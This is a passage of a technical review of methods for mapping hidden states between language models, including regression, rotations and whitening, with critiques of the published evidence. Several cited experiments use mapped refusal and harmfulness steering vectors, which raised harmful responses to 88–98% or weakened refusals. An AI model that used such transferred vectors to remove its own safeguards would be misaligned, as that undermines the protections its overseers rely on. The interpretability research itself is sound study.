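| Sudakov and colleagues | Seven models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, three families | LIMA, a set of varied conversations | About 1,000 |
| *Ventriloquist LLMs*, test of depth | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B | MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | About 1.55 million |
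| Bello and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | The Pile, a large text collection, with some chat | 10 million |
| Chen and colleagues | Pairs within Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 | OpenWebText, a collection of web pages | Up to 92 million (23 million for Gemma-2) |

Finally, the researcher tests the map on texts that were not used to fit it. If the fitting corpus is large and general, the concepts in those texts may not be strictly held out. Ninety million tokens of web pages almost certainly mention bread, for example. We can still require that nobody chose the fitting text with the test concept in mind, and that the researcher uses the same map for every concept.

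### Maps fitted on the concept's own texts

Huang and colleagues report the most impressive results, but their experiment doesn't meet this standard. They moved steering vectors between the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for eleven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and happiness. In their main experiment, they fitted a separate map for each concept on the same texts that define its steering vector.

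The mapped vectors worked about as well as the target model's own. For a concept called AI coordination, Llama-2's own vector raised the average probability of the matching answer from 30% to 75%, while vectors mapped from Qwen2 and Llama-3.1 raised it to 73% and 75%. Vectors for harmfulness raised the share of harmful responses from 0–4% to 88–98%.

Much of this agreement follows from algebra. A concept vector made by averaging is a weighted sum of states, Σ aᵢxᵢ, with positive weights for texts that contain the concept and negative weights for the others. If the map reproduces every fitted pair exactly, so that Mxᵢ = yᵢ, it sends this sum to Σ aᵢyᵢ, which is the target's own concept vector. A least-squares map fitted on fewer texts than dimensions almost always reproduces its pairs. Shuffling which states are paired within each class of texts would give the same mapped concept vector, since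 the class averages would not change.

With more texts than dimensions, the match is no longer exact, but it stays close as long as a linear function of the source states predicts the class labels well. Success here is therefore very weak evidence that the two models organise the concept alike.

The results fit this explanation. For seven of the concepts, the researchers made the vector by averaging differences, and the answer probabilities under mapped and native vectors were always within about 2 percentage points of each other. For the other four, they used the first principal component of the differences, to which the argument does not apply. There the gaps were larger, up to 18 points for fairness. (The two groups of concepts use different measures, so this is only a rough check.)

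A second experiment is more informative because it fits the map on one concept's texts and uses it to move another concept's vector. Huang and colleagues report that the maps generalise across concepts. But the seven concepts with averaged vectors come from one dataset of two-choice questions, and the researchers read the state at the last token. A map fitted on one of these concepts is therefore already fitted to the format the others share.

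### Maps fitted on general text

Bello and colleagues chose their ten million tokens without regard to any concept. For their clearest result, they made a refusal steering vector from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests in one Gemma-2 model, mapped it to the other, and had GPT-4.1 rate the responses to harmful requests. The mapped vector weakened refusals about as much as the target model's own vector. This held for mapping in both directions, although each point on their curves averages only 15 responses.

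Their broader evidence is weaker than it looks. On 13 multiple-choice tasks, they steered the 9B model once with its own vector and once with the mapped one. The mean correlations between the two sets of answer scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. But the correlation is taken over questions, and on some questions one answer scores higher with or without steering, so even two vectors that had no effect would give a correlation of 1. The paper does not include a random vector of the same length as a control, which would show how much of the correlation the mapping explains.

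Scale causes a similar problem in their comparison of SAEs. They regressed the 16,384 decoder directions of an SAE for the 2B model on those of an SAE for the 9B model. The error had a norm of about 114, which they take as strong evidence that the two sets of directions are linearly related. If each direction has length 1, as is common in SAEs, the norm of the whole set is √16,384 = 128. Regression on 3,584 unrelated columns would remove about 22% of the squared norm by chance and leave an error of about 113. On that assumption, the reported fit is no better than chance. The two SAEs were also trained separately, so their features have no common order, and a row-by-row regression was very unlikely to find a relation. The paper's random matrices gave much larger errors, but perhaps only because their entries were larger.

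Chen and colleagues' experiments show more clearly what a map fitted on general text can miss. They mapped language-switching vectors for 20 European languages from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B.

| Language | Responses in the language, 9B's own vector | Responses in the language, mapped vector |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
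| French | 9% | 69% |

Languages that are more common in OpenWebText transferred better, as we should expect from a regression. A language that hardly ever appears in the fitting text contributes almost nothing to the total squared error, so the fit can be badly wrong about it without increasing that total much. Even tens of millions of pairs may therefore leave a rare concept as poorly determined as fifty anchors would. A transferred vector can also outperform the target's own, as in the French row, where the native vector was poor.

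Formats can be rare too. When the same researchers transferred vectors for following instructions between the chat versions of the two models, the results were weaker. They suspect this is because the markers that structure a chat don't occur in OpenWebText.

Their most relevant result for decoding concepts may be a comparison of structural and semantic SAE features. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They counted a feature as structural if it was active on every version (one that responds to the last comma in a list, for example) and as semantic otherwise (one for food, say). They then transferred the SAE from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium and checked whether each feature still contributed to predictions at the same tokens. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features were polarised, with many transferring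 well and many badly. An average over all features would hide the loss of particular concepts that a decoder needs.

When whole SAEs were transferred, the share of variance they failed to explain rose from 11% in GPT-2 small to 39% in GPT-2 medium, and from 21% to 42% between the Gemma-2 models. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because a transferred SAE can only use as many directions as the smaller model has. Transferred SAEs were still useful starting points for further training. For the Pythia pair, they reduced the computation needed to reach a high explained variance by 30–50%.

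Probes transferred better. On average over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to mapped states of Pythia-160M performed nearly as well as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Probes built on a few SAE features transferred less well for distinguishing programming languages and natural languages, unless the researchers retrained them.

### How much the fitting text matters

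*Ventriloquist LLMs* directly compares maps fitted on task data with maps fitted on unrelated text. It uses embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For each of three pairs of models, the researchers trained a classifier on one model's vectors and applied it to vectors mapped from the other model.

| Data for fitting the map | TREC (types of question) | DBpedia (topics of encyclopaedia entries) |
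|---|---|---|
| The task's own training texts | 94–97% | 99% |
| Wikipedia and film reviews only | 58–66% | 54–80% |
| The same, plus 128 texts from the task | 81–87% | 94–97% |
| No map, new classifier trained on 128 texts | 78–83% | 78–93% |

The paper concludes that the relation between two models is largely independent of the task. The TREC figures don't support this very well. Accuracy of around 60% is far above chance (17%), but the map has lost much of what separates one type of question from another. A few examples from the task recover most of the loss, but they can also be used to train a new classifier without a map. The map outperformed that classifier by only 1 to 5 points on TREC, and by 3 to 16 points on DBpedia.

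Results from a self-published forum study of small models are also discouraging. Its author fitted maps between models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 10,000 general prompts. Between Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, a transferred probe for sports news was 97% accurate, compared with 98.6% for the target model's own probe. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 71% for sports news, 64% for toxicity and close to chance for sentiment.

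The study deserves little weight because it tested probe transfer on only one cross-family pair and seems to have matched tokens incorrectly. When predicting the next token from 500 options, Gemma's probe was right 67% of the time and Qwen's 75%. Two probes with those accuracies on the same tokens must agree at least 42% of the time, but the study reports 10% agreement. It probably compared different positions in the text. If the same error affected the fitted maps, their poor results aren't evidence about the models. Sadeghi and Becker, who fitted their maps on Wikipedia sentences, got good probe transfer between larger models of different families.

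### Do linear maps work only at the top of the network?

*Ventriloquist LLMs* reports a result that seems to contradict all the transfers between middle layers. It fitted maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at several depths and passed each mapped state to the target's output head, the matrix that turns a final hidden state into scores for the next token. The resulting hybrid answered 100 exam questions.

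| Depth of the mapped state | Qwen to Llama | Llama to Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0% | 0% |
| One half | 0% | 0% |
| Three quarters | 0% | 0% |
| One block before the end | 67% | 0% |
| End | 70% | 58% |

The paper concludes that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. I think this result is more likely due to the test than to the models.

An output head decodes states from the end of the network. Llama's layer-16 state is only halfway through the 32 layers, and the procedure apparently skips the rest. Even a perfect map to layer 16 would therefore give the head a state it cannot decode properly. The paper doesn't report the obvious control, which is to pass Llama's own layer-16 state to Llama's head. If that also scores about 0%, we can't infer anything about the map from the mapped state's zero.

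Chen and colleagues ran the more suitable test, inserting the mapped state into the middle of the target model and letting its remaining layers finish the computation. They measured next-token loss, where lower is better.

| Source and target | Source alone | Target alone | Source's early layers, then target's later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small to medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
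| Gemma-2-2B to 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

For GPT-2, the hybrid predicts text about as well as the smaller model. The other two hybrids are clearly worse than either of the models they combine, but their predictions are still usable. In the opposite direction, from 9B to 2B, the Gemma-2 hybrid has a loss of 2.73, only 8% above that of the 2B model. Linear maps between middle layers can therefore carry enough information for the rest of a network to make usable predictions.

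This doesn't show whether maps work between models of different families, because all three pairs share a tokenizer and training data, while Qwen and Llama do not. Testing that would require mapping a middle-layer state from Qwen to Llama and running Llama's later layers on it. Until someone does this, the zeros in the middle of the network are poor evidence against cross-family maps, and Chen's losses are only indirect evidence for them.

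How well the maps fitted at the middle layers is unknown. The paper argues that the maps were good because their residual error was about 10⁻¹² at every depth, which would mean that even the middle layers fitted the training pairs to machine precision. That figure can't be the fitting error, because with 1.55 million pairs and at most 4,096 inputs, a perfect fit would require one model's states to be an exact linear function of the other's. An appendix to the same paper reports training losses of about 1.5 for another pair of models. The 10⁻¹² figure is presumably the numerical error of the solver.

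Transferring a single direction between models is also much easier than generating text. A steering vector or a probe needs the map to be accurate for only one direction, and errors in the other few thousand may hardly matter. Generating text requires the correct next token to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary at every step.

Generating text also depends on the tokenizers. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the text correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split text identically. This overlap doesn't fully explain the quality, because it is the same in both directions and the scores can still differ. Text from Mistral-Nemo through the head of Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.1 out of 10, and text in the other direction scored 1.9. Naming concepts need not depend on the tokenizers in this way, so a pair that fails at generating text may still be good enough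 for that.

### Using several source layers at once

One model might compute a property in a single layer while another builds it up over five, so the two models may have no pair of layers at the same stage of processing. Mapping one layer to one layer assumes that such a pair exists. *Many-to-many layer maps* instead predict each target layer from several source layers, which avoids having to choose a single source layer.

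Bello and colleagues give the simplest version, in which the target's state is the sum of all the source's layers, each multiplied by its own matrix, plus an offset. They did not train it because of the compute required. An unpenalised fit would also need at least 131,072 pairs for a source with 32 layers of 4,096 entries, because each output entry would depend on that many inputs.

Sudakov and colleagues reduce the number of coefficients by separating the choice of layers from the change of coordinates. For each target layer, their method, MATCHA, computes a weighted average of the source layers,

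x̃ = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₖxₖ,

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. A small attention mechanism computes the weights from the source states, so they can differ from prompt to prompt. One matrix W, shared by all layers, then carries x̃ into the target's space, and a small nonlinear network F adds a correction. The prediction is Wx̃ + F(Wx̃).

The learned weights mostly follow relative depth, but each target layer combines several neighbouring source layers. The researchers tested the maps on 42 ordered pairs of models by checking whether the mapped state of a new prompt was closest to the target model's state for the same prompt. LIMA has 300 test prompts, so chance accuracy is about 0.3%.

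| Method | Models of similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear regression for each pair of layers | 54% | 62% | 63% |
| One source layer, shared W and F | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| Weighted band of source layers, shared W and F | 83% | 85% | 81% |

Mixing layers improves retrieval by 9 to 12 points over the best single layer chosen by relative depth. Sharing the map across layers, together with the nonlinear correction, improves it by 6 to 19 points. Sharing may help partly because data is scarce. With about 1,000 prompts, a separate regression for each layer has fewer pairs than most of these models have dimensions, whereas a shared matrix gets one pair from every layer of every prompt.

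The researchers also cut the trained map down to its single strongest source layer, and retrieval got much worse. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of using several layers, because the map was trained on all of them. The middle row of the table is the fairer baseline.

The gains were smaller in practical applications. Transferred probes for detecting hallucinated answers reached an AUROC of 0.66–0.69, compared with 0.65–0.66 for the single-layer version, and refusal steering improved more. Pairs involving Gemma did worse than the rest, as they did in text generation, so different tokenizers may not be the only obstacle for those pairs.

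Because the weights depend on the input and F is nonlinear, this design provides no single matrix to apply to a displacement such as a concept vector. The researchers got around this by mapping a whole state into the other model, adding the steering vector there, and mapping the resulting change back. Someone who has only a concept vector, without the states behind it, cannot do that.

### Published learning curves

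None of the learning curves found in these papers shows how quickly a map improves on held-out concepts as the number of pairs grows from dozens to thousands.

The only available curve, already cited from *Ventriloquist LLMs*, runs from 100 to 6,000 samples. Each sample seems to be a whole prompt with many tokens, not a single pair. Prompts in the paper's MMLU data supply almost 390 pairs on average. If the curve's prompts are about that long, it would begin at about 39,000 pairs, more than nine times the width of Llama's states, and level off at 1,000 samples, or nearly 390,000 pairs. These pairs are far from independent, but the rank of the map is no longer the limit anywhere on the curve.

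The training loss rises from 1.41 at 1,000 samples to 1.54 at 6,000, while the test loss stays flat. The paper interprets the rise as overfitting, but overfitting would raise the test loss. Training loss normally rises when a map with a fixed number of coefficients has to fit more data.

Bello and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each report results for one amount of text per map, far above the range in question. The nearest measurement is the retrieval scores from Sudakov and colleagues, who used about 1,000 independent pairs. Plain regression fitted on that many pairs identified the right prompt among 300 more than half the time. But whole prompts on varied subjects are probably easier to tell apart than "bread" and "cake", and results at one sample size don't show how performance would change with 50 pairs or 5,000.

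The missing experiment would not take much compute. It would fit maps on nested lists of 32 to 8,192 words, hold out entire categories, and repeat the fit at each size with shuffled pairs. It should report top-1 retrieval and cosine separately, because retrieval will probably rise at much smaller list sizes than cosine.

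## Whether two models' spaces differ by a rotation

A map fitted by regression can stretch and shear the source model's space in whatever way fits the pairs. A stricter hypothesis is that two models arrange concepts in the same shape and differ only in its orientation. The map between them would then be a *rotation* (with reflections allowed), which keeps all lengths and angles. Probes and displacements would transform by the same rule. Noise in the pairs would distort the map less, but a few dozen anchors would still not determine it.

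### The Procrustes map

Let X and Y again hold the anchors' states, minus each model's mean. The Procrustes map is the rotation R that minimises the total squared distance between Rxᵢ and yᵢ. Since a rotation doesn't change the length of xᵢ, this is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products yᵢ·Rxᵢ. The singular value decomposition writes YᵀX as UΣVᵀ, where the columns uₖ of U are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the columns vₖ of V, and Σ holds non-negative weights σₖ. The sum to maximise becomes

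σ₁(u₁·Rv₁) + σ₂(u₂·Rv₂) + …

A dot product of two unit vectors is at most 1, so the sum is largest when R sends every vₖ to uₖ. This gives

R = UVᵀ.

The matrix YᵀX is, up to a constant, the cross-covariance of the two models over the anchors. As shown earlier, ridge with a heavy penalty approaches the same matrix, so it connects the same pairs of directions as Procrustes. Ridge weights each pair by σₖ, while Procrustes weights all pairs equally, even those the anchors barely support.

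A rotation of d dimensions has d(d−1)/2 unknowns. For d = 4,096 that is 8,386,560, about half as many as a general matrix has. Matching the first anchor direction fixes 4,095 of them. Matching the second fixes 4,094, because its angle with the first is already known, and so on. Fifty anchors supply 49 directions after centring, which fix 199,479 unknowns, or 2.4%. The remaining unknowns describe a rotation of the other 4,047 dimensions, which can turn without moving any anchor, as a globe can spin while its poles stay fixed. This freedom shrinks to a choice of sign only with about 4,096 anchors.

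Murphy and Brostow keep only the matched directions, so their map sends everything outside the anchors' span to zero, as minimum-norm regression does. With 50 random anchors, this gives nearly the same map as heavily penalised ridge regression, because random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular and the weights σₖ are therefore almost equal. But a software routine that multiplies the complete U and V also pairs up the leftover directions arbitrarily, which adds noise. In the idealised model used earlier, with 50 anchors and r = 0.5, this noise reduces the correct candidate's margin over the others from 1.8 standard deviations to 0.2, and top-1 retrieval from a list of 20 falls from nearly half to about 7%.

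### Reasons to expect a rotation

*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every concept vector has the same length in both models and every pair has the same dot product, a rotation maps one model's vectors exactly onto the other's. The converse also holds, because rotations preserve lengths and dot products. Two spaces therefore differ by a rotation exactly when the similarity between every pair of concepts is the same in both models.

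The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) gives a reason to expect such agreement. It holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when trained on different kinds of data. If the world determines how closely "bread" relates to "cake", two good models should represent that relation similarly.

Training alone does not force two language models' spaces to differ only by a rotation. A language model scores each possible next token by a dot product, uₜ·h, between the token's output vector and the final hidden state. If we replace h with Mh for any invertible matrix M and adjust the output vectors to match, every score stays the same, but the angles between hidden states may change completely. Murphy and Brostow cite proofs that cross-entropy training, the usual method for language models, identifies representations only up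 to an invertible linear map. Contrastive training, which is common for embedding models, can identify them up to a rotation.

Before a block processes a hidden state, a normalisation layer called RMSNorm rescales the state to a fixed length. Murphy and Brostow prove that, because of this rescaling, later weights can compensate for a change of basis M only if M is a rotation times a constant.

To see why, suppose M doubles the first of two coordinates. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) keep their directions, so they are the same as before after normalisation. Any compensating matrix must therefore leave both unchanged, which means it leaves every state unchanged. But (1, 1) has become (2, 1), which needs correcting, so no single matrix can compensate for M. LayerNorm, the other common type of normalisation, allows only one further change, a shift that does not affect the vectors in their experiments.

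The angles inside a language model are therefore a real property of what it computes, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not show that two separately trained models have the *same* angles. They also trained small image classifiers with an element-wise function in place of LayerNorm, and a rotation still recovered at least as large a share of what ridge could transfer as it did with LayerNorm. This test could not settle the question because the replacement, like LayerNorm, rules out stretching and shearing. Their remaining explanation is the Platonic hypothesis, which they leave as a conjecture.

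### How far the geometry agrees

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected similarity scores for the effects of model width and choosing the best-matching layers. After the correction, global scores such as CKA no longer rose much with model size, but the overlap between the models' nearest neighbours still did. The paper calls this weaker claim, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods, the Aristotelian view.

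Two models' spaces can agree locally without being rotations of each other. The models could agree on which foods resemble bread and which feelings resemble joy, yet place foods and feelings at different angles to each other. Every concept would then have the same neighbours in both models, but no rotation would carry one space onto the other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They order criteria for agreement by strictness and find that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim about agreement under a strict criterion, while the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weaker ones.

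Gröger and colleagues' result is about how agreement changes with scale, not how well two particular language models agree. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured agreement between models in a set of 16 and found the opposite pattern, with strong global agreement and weak local agreement. Distances in two models correlated at about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences from web text, but at only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours (the nearest 0.5% of sentences).

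The drop from 0.53 to 0.10 probably overstates the disagreement. Correlations fall when distances vary little, as they do among close neighbours. The measure also keeps a pair if it is close in *either* model, which favours pairs on which the models disagree. A second version avoids this selection by weighting pairs smoothly by their closeness in both models. It showed the same pattern, so the models' agreement about close neighbours is likely to be weaker, though by an uncertain amount. This suggests that decoding across models will distinguish "bread" from "furniture" more reliably than "bread" from "cake".

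Two sets of representations can also have similar geometry without sharing coordinates. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call similar geometry "similarity" and shared coordinates "alignment". They trained small transformers on pairs of artificial languages with the same abstract grammar but different words and surface rules. In the middle layers, a sentence and its translation had similar neighbourhoods even when the two languages occupied separate sets of directions. The languages shared directions only when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two.

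A probe trained on one language works on the other without refitting if their coordinates are aligned, but it needs a map first if the spaces are only similar. Models trained separately on the two languages also had similar neighbourhoods, so a high score on a measure that ignores rotations does not identify the rotation between them.

It's tempting to think that matching analogies would at least guarantee a linear map. If "king" minus "queen" equals "man" minus "woman" in both models, and thousands of other analogies match as well, the two spaces seem to have the same linear structure. Gideoni and colleagues prove that this is not enough, using four concepts:

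| Concept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | (1, 1) |
| b | 2 | (2, 1) |
| c | 3 | (3, 2) |
| d | 4 | (4, 2) |

The analogy b − a = d − c holds in both models, but no linear map takes A to B. In A, d is four times a. In B, a is (1, 1) and d is (4, 2), which is not four times a. Adding an offset does not help, because the steps from a to b and from b to c are equal in A but unequal in B. The second coordinate in B holds information that A lacks, and the subtractions in the analogy cancel it out.

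The same paper states that a linear map from A to B exists if and only if every weighted sum of concept vectors that equals zero in A also equals zero in B. Fifty anchors in 4,096 dimensions almost always meet this condition trivially, as explained earlier. It is hard to meet only when there are more concepts than dimensions, or when some weighted sums are close to zero in A and a useful map has to keep them close to zero in B.

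The paper's evidence against alignment comes from comparing images with text. Every text model it tested ranked the correct answer to an analogy in the top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. Cosine similarities differed less than a third as much between two text models as between a text model and a vision model. This is a serious problem for the strong Platonic hypothesis, but a much smaller one for maps between two language models.

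*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a more philosophical critique, argues that measured alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations and that the hypothesis needs evidence from tasks. One way to get such evidence is to transfer a vector from one model to another and test its effect there.

### Rotating words between models

Murphy and Brostow ran this test on *Jacobian-lens vectors*. A word's Jacobian-lens vector at a given layer is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at that position or later. The model's Jacobian records how much each entry of the final hidden state changes when an entry at the earlier layer changes slightly. They average the Jacobian over positions in 256 short passages. If J is this average and uₜ is the output vector for word t, the Jacobian-lens vector is Jᵀuₜ. This gives a vector for every word in the vocabulary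 without requiring a prompt about the word.

They formed 56 directed pairs from 17 language models, which came from five families and had roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 other words that shared no stem with those. Since 6,000 is more than the 4,096 dimensions of our running example, the fit avoids the shortage of directions described above.

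The main measure is based on side effects. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy", and by much more than that of "carburetor". The researchers added the mapped vector to the target model, recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed, and correlated these changes with those produced by the target's own vector. They first removed overall shifts, so that words which rise under any intervention would not inflate the correlation.

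| Map | Correlation at mid-depth | Correlation in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after whitening | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled pairs | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The plain rotation reaches 92% of ridge's correlation at both depths. As mentioned earlier, whitening closes most of the remaining gap. The full map whitens A's vectors, rotates them and then restores B's scale:

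C_B^½ R C_A^(−½),

where C_A and C_B are the two covariances, which the researchers pull slightly towards equal variance in all directions. Each covariance comes from one model alone. What ridge adds to a plain rotation is therefore mostly a matter of scale along each model's own axes, with little shear between the models.

The rotation was better than ridge at promoting the word itself. At mid-depth, the vector mapped by the rotation made its word the most likely of 2,500 candidates 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for ridge and 98.2% for the target's own vector. In late layers, the rotation matched or beat ridge in 49 of the 56 pairs.

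These are strong results for words outside the fitting set, but the split between fitting and test words is not very strict, because six thousand common words probably include close relatives of many test words, such as "puppy" for "dog". The researchers did exclude near neighbours when they moved vectors between language models and image classifiers. In that test, the rotated vectors had only 20–23% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, although the change from text to images may explain the drop.

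Jacobian-lens vectors also differ from the concept vectors in earlier sections because they represent a word the model might say. Part of this structure is already in the output vectors, and a ridge map between those alone reached a correlation of 0.68. But the method also works on hidden states. When the researchers used each word's average hidden state in ordinary text, the rotation scored 0.81 and the ridge map 0.89.

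The most relevant test for held-out concepts used mean-difference vectors for seven character traits in chat models. A rotation fitted on hidden states for 6,000 words, excluding words for the traits, mapped these vectors between model families. On average, the mapped vectors had 57% of the effect of the target model's own vectors (95% interval 38% to 78%). This is encouraging because single words and patterns of behaviour are quite different kinds of concept, but the result rests on only 12 directed pairs of models.

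In a further experiment, a rotation fitted on 139 actions between video classifiers also transferred 35 held-out actions, but this does not show that far fewer anchors are enough for language models. The classifiers recognise only 174 actions, so their Jacobian-lens vectors span at most 173 directions after centring, and the 139 anchors cover up to 138 of them, or 80%. A language model's vocabulary can fill all 4,096 directions, and covering 80% of them would take almost 3,300 anchors.

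### Rotation against regression on hidden states

If a rotation is better for naming concepts and a general linear map is better for predicting states, the same split should appear in other data. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found this split between nine small models, each trained on a different single language. They fitted maps for all 36 pairs on about 4,000 translated sentences per pair, then tested whether the mapped state of a new sentence was closest to its translation among roughly a thousand candidates.

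The rotation found the right translation 88.7% of the time and an affine map 81.4%, but the affine map had a lower squared error, 0.439 against 0.689. A small neural network did no better than the affine map on either measure. Adding the training sentences as candidates widened the gap in retrieval, with the rotation at 77.5% and the affine map at 66.3%.

The paper's explanation is that a rotation preserves the angles on which retrieval depends, whereas regression distorts them to reduce its prediction error. One likely mechanism is shrinkage. When regression cannot predict a direction well, its predictions along that direction fall closer to the mean. Suppose the correct candidate is (10, 4), a wrong one is (10, 1), and the mean is (10, 0). Halving the correct candidate's distance from the mean gives a prediction of (10, 2). This is 5.6 degrees from the wrong candidate and 10.5 degrees from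 the correct one, so retrieval picks the wrong candidate, which is closer to the mean. If shrinkage is the cause, rescaling the regression's predictions to their proper spread should recover much of the lost accuracy, but the paper does not report that test.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the rotation on predicting capitals. They replaced the target model's state for one country in a prompt with the English model's rotated state for another country. In five target languages, 66–85% of replacements raised the target model's probability for the new country's capital, compared with about 50% for random vectors and 76–98% for states from the target model itself. The abstract describes this as flipping the prediction, but any rise in probability counted as a success, even if the predicted capital stayed the same.

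Rotations work less well in the middle layers of more varied models. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) studied four transformers and Mamba, which has no attention. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues reduced each model's states to 100 principal components and rotated all five models' states towards their average, repeating this until the average stopped changing. This method, Generalised Procrustes Analysis, maps every model into one shared space without choosing any of them as the standard. Each fit used 128 short texts, and the test was to find the right text among 32.

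| Study | Layer | Retrieval with rotation | Retrieval with linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Final | 89% | 81% |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Final | 91–93% | 82–85% |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Middle | 26–40% | 56–67% |

The researchers conclude that a rotation helps only where the models have converged, which in their study is the final layer. This is hard to reconcile with the right-hand column, where regression on 128 texts still found the right text more than half the time in the middle layers, when chance is 3%. The models must therefore have a good deal in common there, in a form that a plain rotation of the leading components can't capture.

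Zhou and colleagues' rotations also worked *best* in the middle layers, with English-to-French retrieval peaking at 98% in layer 8 of 12. Their models share one architecture, and the rotations were fitted on thousands of sentences, so the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. The scale of the hidden states is a likely cause, though, as the next part explains.

Gabriel and colleagues also tested what happens when the fitting texts omit a whole category. A space fitted only on ordinary prose retrieved program code and foreign-language texts 45% of the time, and adding such texts to the fit raised this to 84%. When the task was to find one text among ten, retrieval reached 90% for commands and plain lists, which were also missing from the fit, but only 30% for mathematical expressions. Even though they assumed a rotation, the researchers still had to fit on the kinds of content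 they wanted to decode.

### Outlier dimensions and whitening

Hidden states often have a few *outlier dimensions*, whose values are far larger or more variable than those in the other dimensions. In the middle layers of the four transformers Gabriel and colleagues studied, two components accounted for 98–99.8% of the variance.

Such outliers can distort a map for all the other directions. Suppose one direction has a standard deviation of 100 and the directions that represent concepts have a standard deviation of 1. If the fitted rotation turns the large direction by one degree too much, it adds an error of about 100 × sin 1° ≈ 1.7 to the others, which is larger than their own standard deviation. Regression can shrink a direction that causes such errors, but a rotation can't, because it preserves lengths.

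The outliers in the five-model study probably come from the first token of each text. Transformers often give this token a very large state that hardly depends on the content. In three of the four transformers, the first token always had the largest norm. Gabriel and colleagues averaged the states over all tokens of a text, so the first token contributes less to the average in longer texts. A fixed state of norm 5,000 adds 625 to the average of an eight-token text and 500 to that of a ten-token text. The largest direction of variation would then mostly reflect text length. Mamba has no attention, and its first two components held only 10–20% of the variance in the middle layers, which fits this explanation. Leaving out the first token or whitening before the rotation would be an easy test.

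Deleting the largest directions may not help. When Murphy and Brostow removed the ten largest from each model, the cosine between the mapped vectors and the target model's own vectors fell by 0.016, whereas whitening raised it by 0.095. The large directions evidently carry some useful information, so rescaling them worked better than removing them. But this experiment used Jacobian-lens vectors, in which only Gemma-3 models had outlier coordinates. Deletion might work better on late hidden states, where 7 of the 17 models had them.

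Whitening requires a good estimate of the covariance, and a few dozen anchors cannot provide one. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that lets agents pass messages as vectors instead of text, illustrates the danger. It fits a map from the last 64 final-layer hidden states of a message to the input embeddings of the same 64 tokens. To do this, it centres and whitens both sets, rotates one onto the other, and then restores the scale and mean of the embeddings. Final states in Qwen3-4B are about 140 times as long as embeddings, so the system also shortens the vectors. It also moves each vector 30% of the way towards the nearest word in the vocabulary.

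All the agents in each experiment run on the same model, so the results don't directly test maps between models. On each of four models, the system beat the best alternative by an average of 2.4 to 2.9 points across the benchmark tasks, and the paper attributes much of this gain to preserving the geometry of the hidden states.

The formulas do not support that explanation. Sixty-four distinct points in thousands of dimensions are almost always linearly independent, and whitening such a set with its own covariance puts every point at the same distance from every other, whatever their original arrangement. Two such sets match perfectly under some rotation, so undoing the whitening of the embeddings returns the ordinary token embeddings, apart from the effects of repeated tokens and a small regularising constant. The extra information in the hidden states is lost. The gains must therefore have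 some other source, unless the implementation pools enough messages for the number of points to exceed the model's width.

If a researcher whitened 50 anchor words using only the anchors' own covariance, a rotation would fit perfectly for any two models, even if the word pairs were shuffled. The researcher therefore has to estimate the covariances from plenty of ordinary text and should use the anchors only to find the rotation.

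## Choosing anchors and growing a small set

Every method so far has started from a given set of anchors. But some anchors constrain a map more than others, and a researcher with only a few can sometimes use them to find more. Many pairs of models also share a large vocabulary, which supplies thousands of anchors without any labelling.

### Describing a vector by its similarities

Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced relative representations in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). The method does not map one space into the other. It describes each vector by its cosines with a fixed list of k anchors:

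r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ)).

Each model's own vectors are used for the anchors, so both descriptions have k entries even if the models differ in width. In the example below, model B's vectors are copies of model A's, rotated into three dimensions and made 15 times as long.

| Word | In A | In B | Cosine with "bread" in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bread" | (0.8, 0.6) | (10, 11, 2) | |
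| Anchor "flour" | (1, 0) | (5, 10, 10) | 0.80 |
| Anchor "knife" | (0, 1) | (10, 5, −10) | 0.60 |
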